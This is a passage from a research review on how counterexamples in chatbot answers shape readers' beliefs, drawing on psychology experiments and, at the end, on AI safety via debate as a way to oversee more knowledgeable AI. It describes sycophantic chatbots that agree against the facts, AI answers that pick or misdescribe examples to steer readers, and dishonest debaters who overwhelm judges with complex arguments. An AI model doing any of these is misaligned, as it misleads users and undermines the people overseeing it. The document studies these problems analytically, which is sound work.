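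These results suggest that the best time for a counterexample may be after the reader has thought about the question herself. People often ask a chatbot because they haven't done that yet, so the chatbot can't easily arrange it. It could ask a manager for her opinion before describing the firms, but she may find that annoying if she is in a hurry. Zhi and colleagues also varied when people could use the chatbot, rather than what it showed them, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of contrary arguments.

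### Whether users like being contradicted

The people at Miller's talk preferred the friend who questions their decisions, but they were choosing between two descriptions. Users who talk to an AI that disagrees with them may feel differently. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three opinions with a chatbot, including the opinion that a four-day week should become standard. They instructed some chatbots to judge claims on their merits and to disagree when appropriate, while staying respectful. They told others to be supportive, or to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts. The rest received no special instructions.

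In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the chatbots' answers to factual questions. The chatbot that judged claims on their merits was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary chatbot and 9% for the most agreeable one. Yet people rated it less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary chatbot. They didn't change their opinions more often after talking to it, but they were more likely to become less confident than users of the ordinary chatbot.

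Lower confidence may be a good result when the evidence is mixed, but users won't necessarily like it. If they give lower ratings to answers that challenge them, companies that train their models on user ratings could gradually remove the counterexamples, even if these make people's judgements more accurate.

Counterexamples could lower users' approval less, because an AI that mentions a failing firm is qualifying its own claim and need not tell the user that she is wrong. This difference disappears when the AI has just agreed with her, because its claim is then also hers. On one of Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary chatbot sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time. If a manager says she is sure the four-day week will work and the chatbot agrees, she may take the failing firm as a criticism of her own judgement.

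## How a counterexample can strengthen the claim it opposes

Even a manager who doesn't feel criticised may become more confident in the four-day week after reading about the failing firm. The earlier arithmetic doesn't allow for this, because any failing firm would have lowered the chance that most firms had succeeded from 53% to 51%. Real readers also notice which firm the AI picked, how badly it did, how the AI explains the failure and what else is on the list. Any of these can cancel the counterexample's effect, and some can reverse it.

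People who have to think up a long list of counterexamples can also become more confident in the claim, because they find the task hard. The effects below don't depend on that difficulty, so they could occur even when the AI finds all the counterexamples.

### Distant failures

Suppose people learn that Mozart's music produces alpha waves, a kind of brain activity, and have to guess whether the rock band Nirvana's music does too. In *How do people learn from negative evidence*, Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) found that people were more inclined to guess that it does if they also heard that the sound of a falling rock doesn't. One might have expected the counterexample to make them more cautious.

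In the first experiment, 175 Belgian students answered questions like this one on topics ranging from music to types of glass. They gave the equivalent of Nirvana a 35% chance of sharing the property when they knew only about the equivalent of Mozart, and a 54% chance when they also knew about the equivalent of the falling rock.

The students also wrote down a rule to explain what they had learned. After hearing about the falling rock, those whose rule covered all music put the chance that Nirvana's music had the property at 73%, while those whose rule covered only classical music put it at 24%. The falling rock seems to have moved students from narrow rules to the one covering all music. In a second experiment, 79 students answered questions about animals. Those who knew that dogs had a property were more willing to extend it to donkeys if they also knew that magpies lacked it.

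This is *boundary marking*, in which a case without the property shows people how far they can extend it. The inference is reasonable if somebody set out to name a sound without the effect. Let *n* be the number of sounds and |*h*| the number that have the effect according to a rule *h*. If the speaker picks at random from the sounds without the effect, the chance that she picks a particular one, *d*, is

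$$P(d^- \mid h) = \frac{1}{n-|h|}$$

as long as *d* lacks the effect under that rule. Suppose there are 100 sounds, of which 40 are music and 10 of those are classical. If only classical music has the effect, 90 sounds lack it, so the falling rock had a 1 in 90 chance of coming up. If all music has the effect, only 60 sounds lack it, and the chance was 1 in 60. Hearing about the falling rock therefore makes "all music" more likely relative to "only classical" by a factor of

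$$\frac{1/60}{1/90} = \frac{90}{60} = 1.5$$

If the speaker had instead drawn from all 100 sounds, the chance would have been 1 in 100 under both rules. The falling rock would then show only that not every sound has the effect.

A helpful speaker wouldn't pick at random. If only classical music had the effect, she would name something just outside it, such as the heavy metal band Metallica. If she goes as far as a falling rock, the listener can infer that all the music in between has the effect. Voorspoels and colleagues simulated this with the kind of teacher-and-learner reasoning described earlier. They used 100 sounds again, but made 50 of them music. Their figures imply these chances that Nirvana's music has the effect:

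| What the listener assumes about the falling rock | Chance for Nirvana |
|---|---|
| She hasn't heard about it yet | 50% |
| Someone drew it at random from all sounds | 43% |
| Someone drew it at random from the sounds without the effect | 58% |
| Someone chose it to be helpful | 70% |

The third experiment, with 200 American participants, tested whether this assumption matters to people. Some questions included a negative case, such as a waterfall, which does not produce alpha waves. One group read that people in an earlier experiment had judged this case helpful. The other group picked one of 49 face-down cards, each supposedly showing a random fact, and saw the same case whichever card they picked.

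With the helpful story, the negative case made people extend the property further. The effect size *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers, was 0.41. With the cards it was 0.07, close to zero. The practice questions also differed between the groups, to make each story believable, so the story may not explain all of the difference.

Children make a similar distinction. *Accentuate the negative* reports that 98 children aged three to five generalised more from examples that included a negative case, but only if the experimenter had selected the examples deliberately. Earlier experiments in *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation* (2007) found that a negative example supports generalisation in adults as well as young children.

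### A dairy farm and a hotel

An AI could cause the same inference by accident. Suppose it says that four-day weeks don't hurt output, describes the three software firms, then adds a dairy farm that tried the shorter week and produced less milk because cows need milking every day. The farm is a real counterexample to the claim as stated. But a hotel manager may reason that if hotels had run into trouble, the AI would have mentioned one. She would then be more confident that a four-day week would work at her hotel, although the answer contains no evidence about hotels.

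Her reasoning is sound if the AI looked through the failures and chose the one most like the successful firms. If it took the first striking failure its search returned, many hotels may have failed too.

The effect also depends on what the reader believed before. The dairy farm rules out the idea that four-day weeks work everywhere, which was one reason to expect them to work at hotels. In the simulation, listeners gave "all sounds" only about a 13% chance before they heard about the falling rock, so ruling it out did little to lower their estimate for Nirvana. Suppose a listener starts with a 50% chance for "all sounds" and 25% each for "all music" and "only classical". If she thinks the speaker drew the falling rock at random from the sounds without the effect, her estimate for Nirvana falls from 75% to 64%. Boundary marking should therefore mislead readers more when they are unsure how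 far the claim extends than when they have taken "four-day weeks work" to mean that they nearly always do.

A failure closer to her own case should not reassure her in the same way. If the AI describes a restaurant that couldn't cover its Friday shifts, she can no longer assume that only farms have this trouble. People seem to expect close counterexamples from an informant who knows the subject. In Lawson's *Teachers Know Best*, adults preferred negative examples that were close to the category, but only when the informant was competent. A reader who thinks the AI is competent may therefore infer more from its choice of a distant example, such as a dairy farm, than she would if a stranger had mentioned it.

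An AI can also weaken the inference by explaining its choice. If it says, "This was the first failure the search found, and it may not be typical," that gives the hotel manager no reason to think hotels are safe. If the AI says nothing, she may well assume it chose the example to be helpful. In the first two experiments by Voorspoels and colleagues, nobody told the students how the cases had been chosen, and the researchers think the students assumed the experimenter was giving them relevant information.

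However, Bosch's *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set* found that when only some members of a group had a property, more varied contrast cases from outside the group made people less willing to extend the property to new members, whatever they assumed about the sampling. When every member had the property, varying the contrast cases made no difference.

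Claims about firms are usually of the mixed kind, since some firms in any industry will do badly. Bosch's participants seemed to think the property belonged to particular subgroups, although no such subgroups existed. Similarly, a hotel manager may be reassured by one failure of the four-day week at a workplace unlike hers, but if she reads about failures at a farm, a school and a bus company, she might suspect that it suits only certain workplaces.

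Voorspoels and colleagues leave open how much the assumption of helpfulness matters in subjects that people understand less well. They also used categories that fit inside one another, as classical music fits inside music and music inside sound, whereas kinds of workplace overlap. A hotel is like a software firm in having a booking system and like a dairy farm in having to run every day, and a manager who thinks of the second likeness first will take the dairy farm as a warning.

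### Feeble failures

A prosecutor who calls a single witness with only circumstantial evidence has made the defendant look slightly more guilty, if one considers the testimony alone. A juror may still become less sure of his guilt, because a prosecutor with something better would presumably have used it. This is the *weak evidence effect*, in which weak evidence for a conclusion lowers belief in it because people infer that nothing stronger exists. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it with a model of a speaker who wants to persuade:

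$$P_S(u \mid w, w^*) \propto \exp\{\alpha\,[\,U_\text{epi}(u;w) + \beta\, U_\text{pers}(u;w^*)\,]\}$$

Here *u* is the evidence the speaker shows, *w* is the truth and *w*\* is what she wants the listener to believe. The first *U* measures how well the evidence would lead a trusting listener to the truth, and the second measures how well it would lead him to *w*\*. The number β sets how much the speaker cares about persuading, and α sets how consistently she picks the option that best serves her aims. At β = 0 she only informs. As β grows, she increasingly picks the most persuasive evidence she can truthfully show. A listener who knows this uses Bayes' rule to infer the truth from her choice, and treats weak evidence as a sign that she had nothing better.

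The researchers tested the model with a game. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge can't. One contestant earns money if the judge decides that the average is above 5 inches, and the other if he decides that it is below. Each may show him one stick. If the first contestant shows a six-inch stick and the judge takes it at face value, he should expect the other four to average 5 inches, which makes the overall average

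$$\frac{6 + 4 \times 5}{5} = 5.2$$

But if she would always show her longest stick, the other four must be between 1 and 6 inches. They should average about 3.5, and the overall average is then about

$$\frac{6 + 4 \times 3.5}{5} = 4.0$$

So a stick that is longer than 5 inches can be good evidence that the average is shorter.

In the experiment, 723 people first predicted which stick each contestant would show from a sample set, then acted as judges. About two-thirds (485 people) expected each contestant to lead with the strongest stick. When they saw a weak one, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their belief in that contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 is undecided. Among people who had expected a weaker stick, the average was 50.1, so weak evidence backfired only among those who had expected the strongest stick.

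The researchers didn't assign people to these groups, so something else could explain the difference. For example, people who paid less attention might make odd predictions and also judge less sharply. Barnett and colleagues checked for this and found that the groups did about equally well on tests of attention.

Nobody in the stick contest read a counterexample or an AI's answer, so applying the result to either is an inference. Suppose that an AI describes its three successful firms and adds one where output fell by 1% for a month. Before seeing this firm, the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one firm suffered badly. She believes that if there is such a firm, the AI would find it and show it 80% of the time, and would otherwise show the mild case. If there is no such firm, the AI can show only the mild case. After reading about the 1% fall, she should put the chance of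 a bad failure at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} = 17\%$$

The counterexample has made the four-day week look safer. If she thought the AI would have shown the mild case either way, her estimate would have stayed at 50%.

When the opponent in the experiment replied with a stick of his own, most judges moved towards his view. But those who saw a seven-inch stick followed by a weak four-inch reply became slightly more confident that the average was above five inches. This is the closest the experiment came to a counterexample strengthening the claim it opposed. Barnett and colleagues show this result in a graph but don't test whether it could be due to chance.

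The opponent in that game wanted to win, whereas an AI that has just made a claim might seem to be protecting it. A suspicious reader will expect the AI to pick the mildest counterexample it can find, so she will learn little from a mild one. A reader who trusts the AI to have looked for the strongest counterexample should be more likely to take a mild one as support for the claim. Her trust may be misplaced, since the language models in the number game described earlier mostly tested cases that agreed with their guesses.

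The reader also has to recognise that the counterexample is weak. The judges knew that sticks ran from 1 to 9 inches, so they could see that six was unimpressive. A reader who doesn't know how much output normally varies from month to month may think 1% is a serious fall. The counterexample would then weaken her belief in the claim, although it shouldn't.

If the AI has checked all forty firms and the worst result was a 1% fall, the reader is right to be reassured, and the AI should tell her about the search. If it hasn't searched thoroughly, it can say that worse cases may exist, so that she has no reason to infer that the 1% fall is the worst. Leaving out the weak counterexample might also be better than showing it alone, because a reader who sees no failures can at least wonder whether the AI looked for any.

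### Answered objections

Some participants in the stick contest said they wouldn't expect a contestant to show the strongest stick first. One wrote that the aim was to "show some variation to gain trust". An AI could also gain trust by mentioning a failure. A reader who sees it admit exceptions may more readily believe its claim and its examples of three successful firms.

Persuasion researchers have studied this for decades by comparing one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which raise an objection and either refute it or leave it unanswered. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants in a review that the blog post *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* summarises. Outside advertising, messages that refuted the objection were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that left it unanswered were less persuasive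 than one-sided messages and no more credible. However, average differences in this kind of research are small, and individual studies often find the opposite.

An AI answer can leave an objection standing, as in "Output held up at three firms but fell at a call centre", or refute it, as in "Output fell at a call centre, but only because it closed on Fridays, which most firms don't need to do". If O'Keefe's pattern holds for AI answers, the first answer should lower readers' belief in the claim, and the second could raise it above the level that three successes alone would produce.

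The earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues fits the first half of this pattern. People who had read arguments for both answers gave less weight to what GPT-3.5 then wrote, and neither argument refuted the other.

The effect also depends on what the reader already knows. *Counterargument availability and the effects of message structure on persuasion* reports an experiment in which 150 people read a message about an unfamiliar issue, some of them after receiving counterarguments. Those people found a message more persuasive when it began by acknowledging the counterarguments than when it mentioned them at the end or not at all. Opening with the counterarguments was the least persuasive approach for people who had not received any beforehand.

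A call centre manager who already worries about unanswered phones is like the people who knew the counterarguments. If the AI raises her worry before she does, she may conclude that it has taken phones into account and still recommends the four-day week, so the counterexample could reassure the person most at risk. Someone who had never thought about phones learns of a new problem instead, and could worry about it even if they have no phones to answer.

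According to the same work, an inadequate refutation may strengthen people's defences and make the message less persuasive. That would protect readers from an AI that answers its counterexamples badly, provided they notice. They might not, because a language model can write a fluent rebuttal even when its argument is weak.

A bad rebuttal can look like a good one, as with the monster-barring in Lakatos's dialogue. Redefining the four-day week to exclude the call centre adds no evidence for the claim, but it can make the claim more convincing because the reader has seen an objection raised and apparently answered. The effect could be stronger still if the AI first misdescribes the call centre to make it easier to dismiss.

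Reading refuted objections can also help people resist later ones. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed *inoculation*, by analogy with vaccines. People who read a weakened attack on one of their beliefs, together with a refutation, were better able to resist a stronger attack afterwards. He tested this on beliefs that people rarely hear questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Reading refuted attacks protected these beliefs better than reading supporting arguments, even when the later attack used different arguments.

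Inoculation is useful when the belief is true, and educators use it to prepare people for misinformation. With a contested claim, it could do harm. A manager who has watched the AI explain away one failed four-day week may be quicker to dismiss the next one she hears about, perhaps from a friend in her own industry. But McGuire's participants started out almost certain of their beliefs, while a reader who has just encountered a claim about working hours has no settled belief to protect. The effect may be smaller for her, or she may form her first opinion from the rebuttal.

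An AI should still answer a counterexample when it has evidence for the answer, and it should hold its supporting examples to the same standard. If one person gets a headache after eating MSG, for instance, the reader needs to know that many people get headaches without eating it.

### Minor failures beside serious ones

An AI may list everything it found in order to be thorough. Alongside the call centre that lost customers, it mentions a firm that had trouble booking meeting rooms and another whose staff disagreed about which day to take off. Through an effect psychologists call *dilution*, the small problems can make the large one seem less serious, even though a longer list looks like a stronger warning.

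Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, found this effect in American drug advertisements. Regulators require these advertisements to describe side effects as well as benefits, and they usually list serious and trivial side effects together. In the first of six experiments, 804 people heard a commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and the other half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation.

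People who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe, at 5.43 out of 7 compared with 5.62. On average, they remembered slightly more of the serious side effects than the other group did, so they hadn't missed them. The pooled effect size across the experiments, with 3,059 participants in total, was 0.285.

Sivanathan and Kakkar explain this by averaging. A reader who added up her concerns would become more worried with each new problem, but people seem to average them. Suppose that she scores the call centre's lost customers 9 out of 10 for seriousness and each of the two trivial problems 2. The total rises from 9 to 13, but the average falls to

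$$\frac{9 + 2 + 2}{3} = 4.3$$

The last experiment supports this explanation and suggests a remedy. It used an invented sleeping pill with four serious side effects, including severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts. People who read only about these rated their severity at 5.85. Adding headache and dry mouth to the list lowered the rating to 5.52. A third group saw all six, with the serious ones in larger, bold red type, and gave a rating of 5.84. Highlighting the serious side effects removed the dilution while keeping the minor ones on the list.

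An AI can do this with structure, by giving the call centre its own paragraph and then saying that a few other firms reported small scheduling problems. Evenly formatted bullet points, which chatbots often produce, instead give every item the same visual weight. If the answer has room for only one counterexample, other counterexamples can't dilute it.

The experiments measured how severe the side effects seemed, which may not change what people do. The shorter list didn't directly make the drugs less attractive. The researchers found only an indirect link, in which people who thought the side effects milder also found the drug more appealing. Also, the side effects all belong to one drug, while the failures in an AI's list belong to separate firms. A reader might average the seriousness of the failures but still count the firms, and conclude that problems are common but mild.

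That may explain an apparent conflict with the 1996 study by Wänke and colleagues, in which people who read longer lists of arguments found them more persuasive. The writers of those lists had to come up with more arguments for the same position, and the extra ones may have been only a little weaker than the rest, whereas a trivial problem is much weaker than a serious one. More counterexamples could therefore help when they are of similar strength and hurt when most of them are minor.

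Readers probably average the supporting examples too. A firm where output rose by 20% may look less impressive next to two where it rose by 1%. So if an AI lists every weak failure to be fair to the other side, but leaves out the weakest successes, it would tilt the answer towards its own claim.

### Telling the effects apart in an AI answer

The experiments above used arguments, sticks, sounds and advertisements, so an AI developer who wants to know whether counterexamples backfire would need to test them in answers about cases. The test suggested earlier, which compares three successful firms alone with the same firms plus a failing one, could be extended by varying what follows the successes:

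| Added to the three successes | Result that would show the effect |
|---|---|
| A dairy farm that lost milk | Hotel managers become more confident about hotels than with no counterexample |
| A software firm whose output fell by 1% | Readers think serious failures are rarer than with no counterexample |
| A call centre that lost customers, with a rebuttal | Readers believe the claim more than with no counterexample |
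| The same call centre with two trivial failures | Readers are less worried than with the call centre alone |

The last row makes a different comparison because the evidence for dilution supports a weaker conclusion. Sivanathan and Kakkar compared a list of serious and trivial side effects with a list of only serious ones, but never with no side effects. Their results suggest that adding trivial failures can weaken a good counterexample's effect, but not that it leaves the reader more confident than if the AI had mentioned no failures.

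The test would also need more than one question. The dairy farm example could make a hotel manager think that four-day weeks fail more often overall but are safer for hotels. If readers were asked only whether four-day weeks work, these two changes might cancel out. They would therefore need to be asked to estimate the overall success rate, the chance of a serious failure and the chance of success at a workplace like their own.

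Some groups should also be told how the AI chose its counterexample. If the dairy farm reassures hotel managers when they are told the AI picked it carefully, but not when they are told it was drawn at random, then their assumption about the selection explains the reassurance. Telling groups how the example was chosen would also help with the feeble failure, since the stick contest could only compare people who already had different expectations.

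A small test could miss effects of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference the size of the pooled dilution effect, a test would need about 190 people in each group. For the smaller effect in the Cymbalta experiment, it would need more than 500 in each group. The experiment in which GPT-3.5 argued both sides of claims from Wikipedia had 16 in each group.

Finally, a rise in confidence isn't always a mistake. If 38 of the 40 firms succeeded and a reader first expects 28 successes, a mild counterexample that raises her estimate to 33 brings her closer to the truth. Researchers should therefore use claims with known success rates, some high and some low. If a counterexample raises confidence in both kinds of claim, it does so regardless of the facts.

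## The regress problem when counterexamples are selected too

The dairy farm reassured the hotel manager because she didn't know how the AI had picked it. She had the same trouble with the three successful firms, and the counterexample was supposed to get her out of it. This is the *regress problem*, the objection that counterexamples are themselves selected and so need the same correction as the examples they accompany. The argument has four premises:

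1. Readers cannot tell how far to trust chosen examples unless they know how the AI chose them.
2. Counterexamples that the same AI chooses are in the same position.
3. They therefore need the same correction.
4. So does every later correction.

If all four hold, adding counterexamples cannot by itself tell readers how far to discount what they read.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since the same three successful firms supported an estimate of 80% or 50% depending on how the AI had picked them. General distrust of chatbots doesn't help a reader, because she still doesn't know how much to discount the examples. The other premises are easier to dispute.

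### Failures that count however the AI found them

One real counterexample refutes the claim that every firm keeps up its output after shortening its week, even if the AI searched thousands of firms to find it. The reader needs to know only that the firm shortened its week and that its output fell, and neither fact depends on how the AI found the firm. So selection doesn't weaken a counterexample to a universal claim the way it weakens a supporting example.

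Some claims about numbers work the same way. If the AI says that at most two of the forty firms failed, three failing firms prove it wrong. Twenty failing firms would refute the claim that most of the forty succeeded. Real failures always set a minimum for the total number of failures, whoever picked them, but that minimum is usually too low to be much use. For example, if the AI shows three successes and one failure, the total number of successes could still be anything from 3 to 39.

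The call centre that closed on Fridays is also a useful warning to a manager with phones to answer, however the AI found it.

The regress therefore mostly affects claims about proportions, which include most of the general claims that chatbots make. A reader who wants to know how many exceptions there are still has to ask how the AI chose the counterexample she saw.

### What a stated selection rule adds

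The AI could tell her how it chose the failing firm. It might call the firm "a counterexample", "the strongest counterexample found" or "a random draw", and she should reach a different conclusion from each label.

Suppose she knows that the AI picked the three successful firms to suit its claim. She still thinks there is a 53% chance that most of the forty firms succeeded, and that any failure is equally likely to be slight or serious, whatever happened at other firms. "A counterexample" means the AI looked for failures and took one without regard to how bad it was. "The strongest one found" means it checked all forty firms and took the worst result. "A random draw" means it picked one of the other 37 firms at random before looking at the results.

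| What the AI calls the failing firm | Chance that most firms succeeded, if output fell slightly | The same chance, if output fell sharply |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample | 51% | 51% |
| The strongest one found | Over 99% | 50% |
| A random draw | 27% | 27% |

A firm with a slight fall can thus be almost conclusive evidence for the claim or fairly strong evidence against it, depending on how it was chosen. If it was the worst of the forty, there were probably only one or two failures, since the chance of ten failures all being slight is about 1 in 1,000. If it was drawn at random, failures are probably common, because a random draw is more likely to pick a failing firm when there are many.

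Counterexamples don't need the same correction once the reader knows the rule used to select them, but the rule has to be specific. If the AI presents a slight fall as "the strongest one found" after searching ten of forty firms, that fall is weak evidence about the other thirty, so the AI should say how many it checked.

A random draw may not produce a counterexample. If the AI had drawn a successful firm, the reader's 53% would have risen to 78%, which is useful to know, but she still wouldn't have seen what failure looks like. A different kind of rule can give her both useful information and an example of failure. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, describe a result by Fishman and Hagerty about a speaker who sees several equally reliable signals, wants to give a good impression and can show only one. The listener does best to put the signals in a fixed order and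 infer from the one she sees that all the earlier ones were bad.

For counterexamples, the AI could list the forty firms alphabetically and show the first one that failed, along with its place in the list. If it is twelfth, output held up at the eleven firms before it. A reader who started with all success rates equally likely should then expect a success rate among the remaining firms of

$$\frac{11+1}{12+2} = 86\%$$

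If the first failure is second in the list, she should expect 50%. This works as long as a firm's name has nothing to do with its output.

### Why the AI should commit to a rule in advance

One might think that a reader who knows the AI's bias has no need of a rule, because she can allow for the bias herself. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, show why that isn't enough. In their model, a sender sees several true anecdotes and passes one to a receiver, who then chooses an action *a*. The sender would like the action to be a little different from the one that suits the receiver:

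$$u_S = -(a-(\theta+M_S))^2 \qquad u_R = -(a-(\theta+M_R))^2$$

Here θ is the state of the world, such as the typical change in output after a firm shortens its week. Each anecdote is θ plus random noise. *M* is a personal preference, with *S* for the sender and *R* for the receiver. Each loses more the further the action is from their ideal.

A sender with many anecdotes almost certainly has one very close to θ. Unless she is bound to a rule for choosing, she will still send one near the most extreme she has, even when her preference differs only slightly from the receiver's. The receiver knows her preference and how many anecdotes she has, so he corrects for the bias and isn't misled on average. But extreme anecdotes vary more than typical ones, so his estimate is less precise than it could have been. When the noise produces very extreme anecdotes often enough, he may even do better with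 a sender who has only a few anecdotes and shares his preferences. So an AI that can search ten thousand firms might be a worse guide than a friend who knows of only two but shares the receiver's preferences.

If the sender can commit to a rule for choosing which anecdote to send, the difference in preferences no longer matters. For common kinds of noise, she will generally send the most representative one. Commitment therefore helps even a receiver who already corrects perfectly for the sender's selection. A chatbot's reader should gain more, because she usually knows neither the AI's leanings nor how many cases it looked through.

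### Checking whether the AI followed its rule

An AI can still pick a firm to suit its claim and call it a random draw. The reader then has to decide whether to believe that label, just as she had to decide whether to trust the examples.

But a label is easier to check than a general impression of fairness. A developer can have a separate program make the random draw and record it, so nobody has to rely on the model's description of what it did. The alphabetical rule is even easier to check. If the AI shows the twelfth firm although the second one failed, anyone who knows about the second firm can name it to show that the AI broke the rule.

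Confirming that the AI was honest takes longer than showing that it was dishonest, because somebody has to look up all eleven earlier firms. People also make mistakes when they check, so the guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on both how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a reader has a 5% chance of misjudging each firm, she has a 43% chance of making at least one mistake in eleven. Few readers would try to check all eleven, so an outside auditor might have to check a sample of answers for them.

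A rule can't correct the list it works from, either. If firms that quietly dropped the four-day week are missing from the list of forty, the AI can follow its rule exactly and still give the wrong impression. Readers may also ignore a rule even when they understand it, as many of Enke's participants did. The AI should therefore do the inference for them and write "output held up at eleven of the first twelve firms", instead of only giving the rule.

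### Letting an opponent choose

The last premise, that every later correction needs correcting too, assumes that each new selector is as suspect as the one before. But a new selector may have a reason to do the job properly, which is why courts have someone other than the prosecutor present the defence.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition of this kind brings out the facts. They assume that the parties can leave things out but that the decision-maker can verify whatever they present. A sceptical, well-informed decision-maker may need to hear from only one party. Suppose the reader knows that there are forty firms and the AI favours the four-day week. She can assume that every firm it leaves out was a failure. If the AI shows three successes, she will infer 37 failures, so if 28 firms succeeded, it has reason to show all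 28.

Most readers aren't that sceptical, and they rarely know how many cases exist. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to protect them. Two AIs that both favour the four-day week could both leave out the failures. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for scepticism and prior knowledge. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a condition for this, which is that whatever the truth is, one of the parties must want it known. If one AI argues for the four-day week and another argues against it, the first will show the 28 successes and the second the 12 failures. Even a reader who believes everything she sees will then know about all the cases.

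However, an opponent doesn't solve the problem if the answer has to be short. If each AI can show only three firms, the reader will see three successes and three failures whether 3 firms succeeded, 37 did, or any number in between. She would then put the chance that most firms succeeded at 49%, hardly different from the 51% she had after seeing one failing firm.

### How one case answers another

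Glazer and Rubinstein asked what a listener can learn from a debate with room for only two arguments. Their model has five facts, each of which supports one side or the other, and the listener wants to side with the majority. If the facts are about five firms, the first AI tries to show that output held up at a majority of them, and the second that it fell at a majority. Neither can lie or present a case that helps the other side.

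There are 32 possible patterns of success and failure. If only the first AI speaks and the reader believes it whenever it can show any two successes, she is wrong in 10 of them, namely all the patterns with exactly two successes. She does better if she sorts the firms into a group of three and a pair beforehand, and demands two successes from the same group. That leaves four mistakes. When both AIs speak at once and show one firm each, the best possible rule makes five mistakes. When the second AI replies after seeing the first one's choice, the best rule makes only three. One such rule is:

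| Firm the first AI shows as a success | Failures that would win the debate for the second AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the first AI shows that firm 1 succeeded, the second can win only by showing that firm 2 failed. A failure at firm 4 is just as bad for the four-day week, but it loses the debate because the second AI would have cited firm 2 if firm 2 had failed, so the reader can infer that it succeeded. How persuasive a counterexample is therefore depends on which example it answers, even though the firms are unrelated.

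People seem to have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had just shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with only one of four cities where it had improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. A third group had to answer an expert's report on Tuesday's television programmes, and 69% preferred to cite Wednesday's report over Thursday's. These were informal surveys of which reply students would choose, and they didn't test how people judge the replies they hear.

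This suggests that when an AI cites a successful software firm as an example, its counterexample should be a software firm that failed, if there is one. If it cites a failed dairy farm instead, readers may think that no software firm did badly.

Adding an opponent doesn't always lead to fewer mistakes than a good rule for a single speaker, though. The rule in the table is hard to remember, and Glazer and Rubinstein think that real debates use rules people can express in ordinary words. One such rule is that a speaker must answer an Asian city with another Asian city, and a non-Asian city with another non-Asian city. With two cities in one group and three in the other, that rule leads to seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to show two favourable cities from the same group leads to only four.

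They also mention a debate that produces no mistakes. The first AI claims that three of the five firms succeeded and names them. The second AI searches those three for a failure and wins if it can show one. The reader has to check only one firm to learn whether the majority succeeded.

### Debate between two AIs

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose much the same arrangement for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. A person may be unable to spot the flaw in an AI's answer, so one could train a system to point out flaws. But its criticisms may also be flawed, and so may any criticisms of those. To end this regress, they propose a zero-sum debate in which two AIs take turns making short statements until neither predicts that it can change a human judge's mind. The judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful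 information.

One of their examples, about counting prime numbers, shows how a judge can settle a question about an enormous number of cases by checking one. The same method works for the forty firms. Suppose the first AI claims 28 successes when there were only 20. It must split this total between the two halves of the list, say 15 in the first twenty firms and 13 in the other twenty. At least one of these numbers must be false, and the second AI says which. The first AI then splits that number in the same way. After at most six rounds they disagree about a single firm, which the reader looks up. If the first AI had told the truth, the second would have had no false number to point to.

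In theory, this solves the regress problem completely. The reader gets the proportion she wanted without anyone having to choose a representative example. It requires an agreed list, two AIs that know every result, and a reader who can verify one result.

Debate also rests on a more general claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. Their first test used a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. The debaters could choose which pixels it saw but couldn't alter them, much as an AI can choose among true examples. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

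Tests with people have had less consistent results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that emerged in 2020, when debaters on the wrong side built arguments so long and complicated that their honest opponents couldn't rebut them briefly. Early experiments with questions about short stories found no benefit from debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a benefit, perhaps because the judges couldn't read the story themselves, could question the debaters and could let the debate run for as long as they liked.

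### Recent debates with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds and answered the judge's questions. In others, a single copy argued for the side the researchers assigned it, which was correct about half the time.

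Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Judges with mainstream views gained most from having an opponent. With the single adviser, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Sceptics were also more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but the difference could be due to chance.

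A real chatbot is right more than half the time, so the comparison flatters debate. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of claims the adviser gets right, it does as well as a debate when

$$0.84p + 0.37(1-p) = 0.70 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 70\%$$

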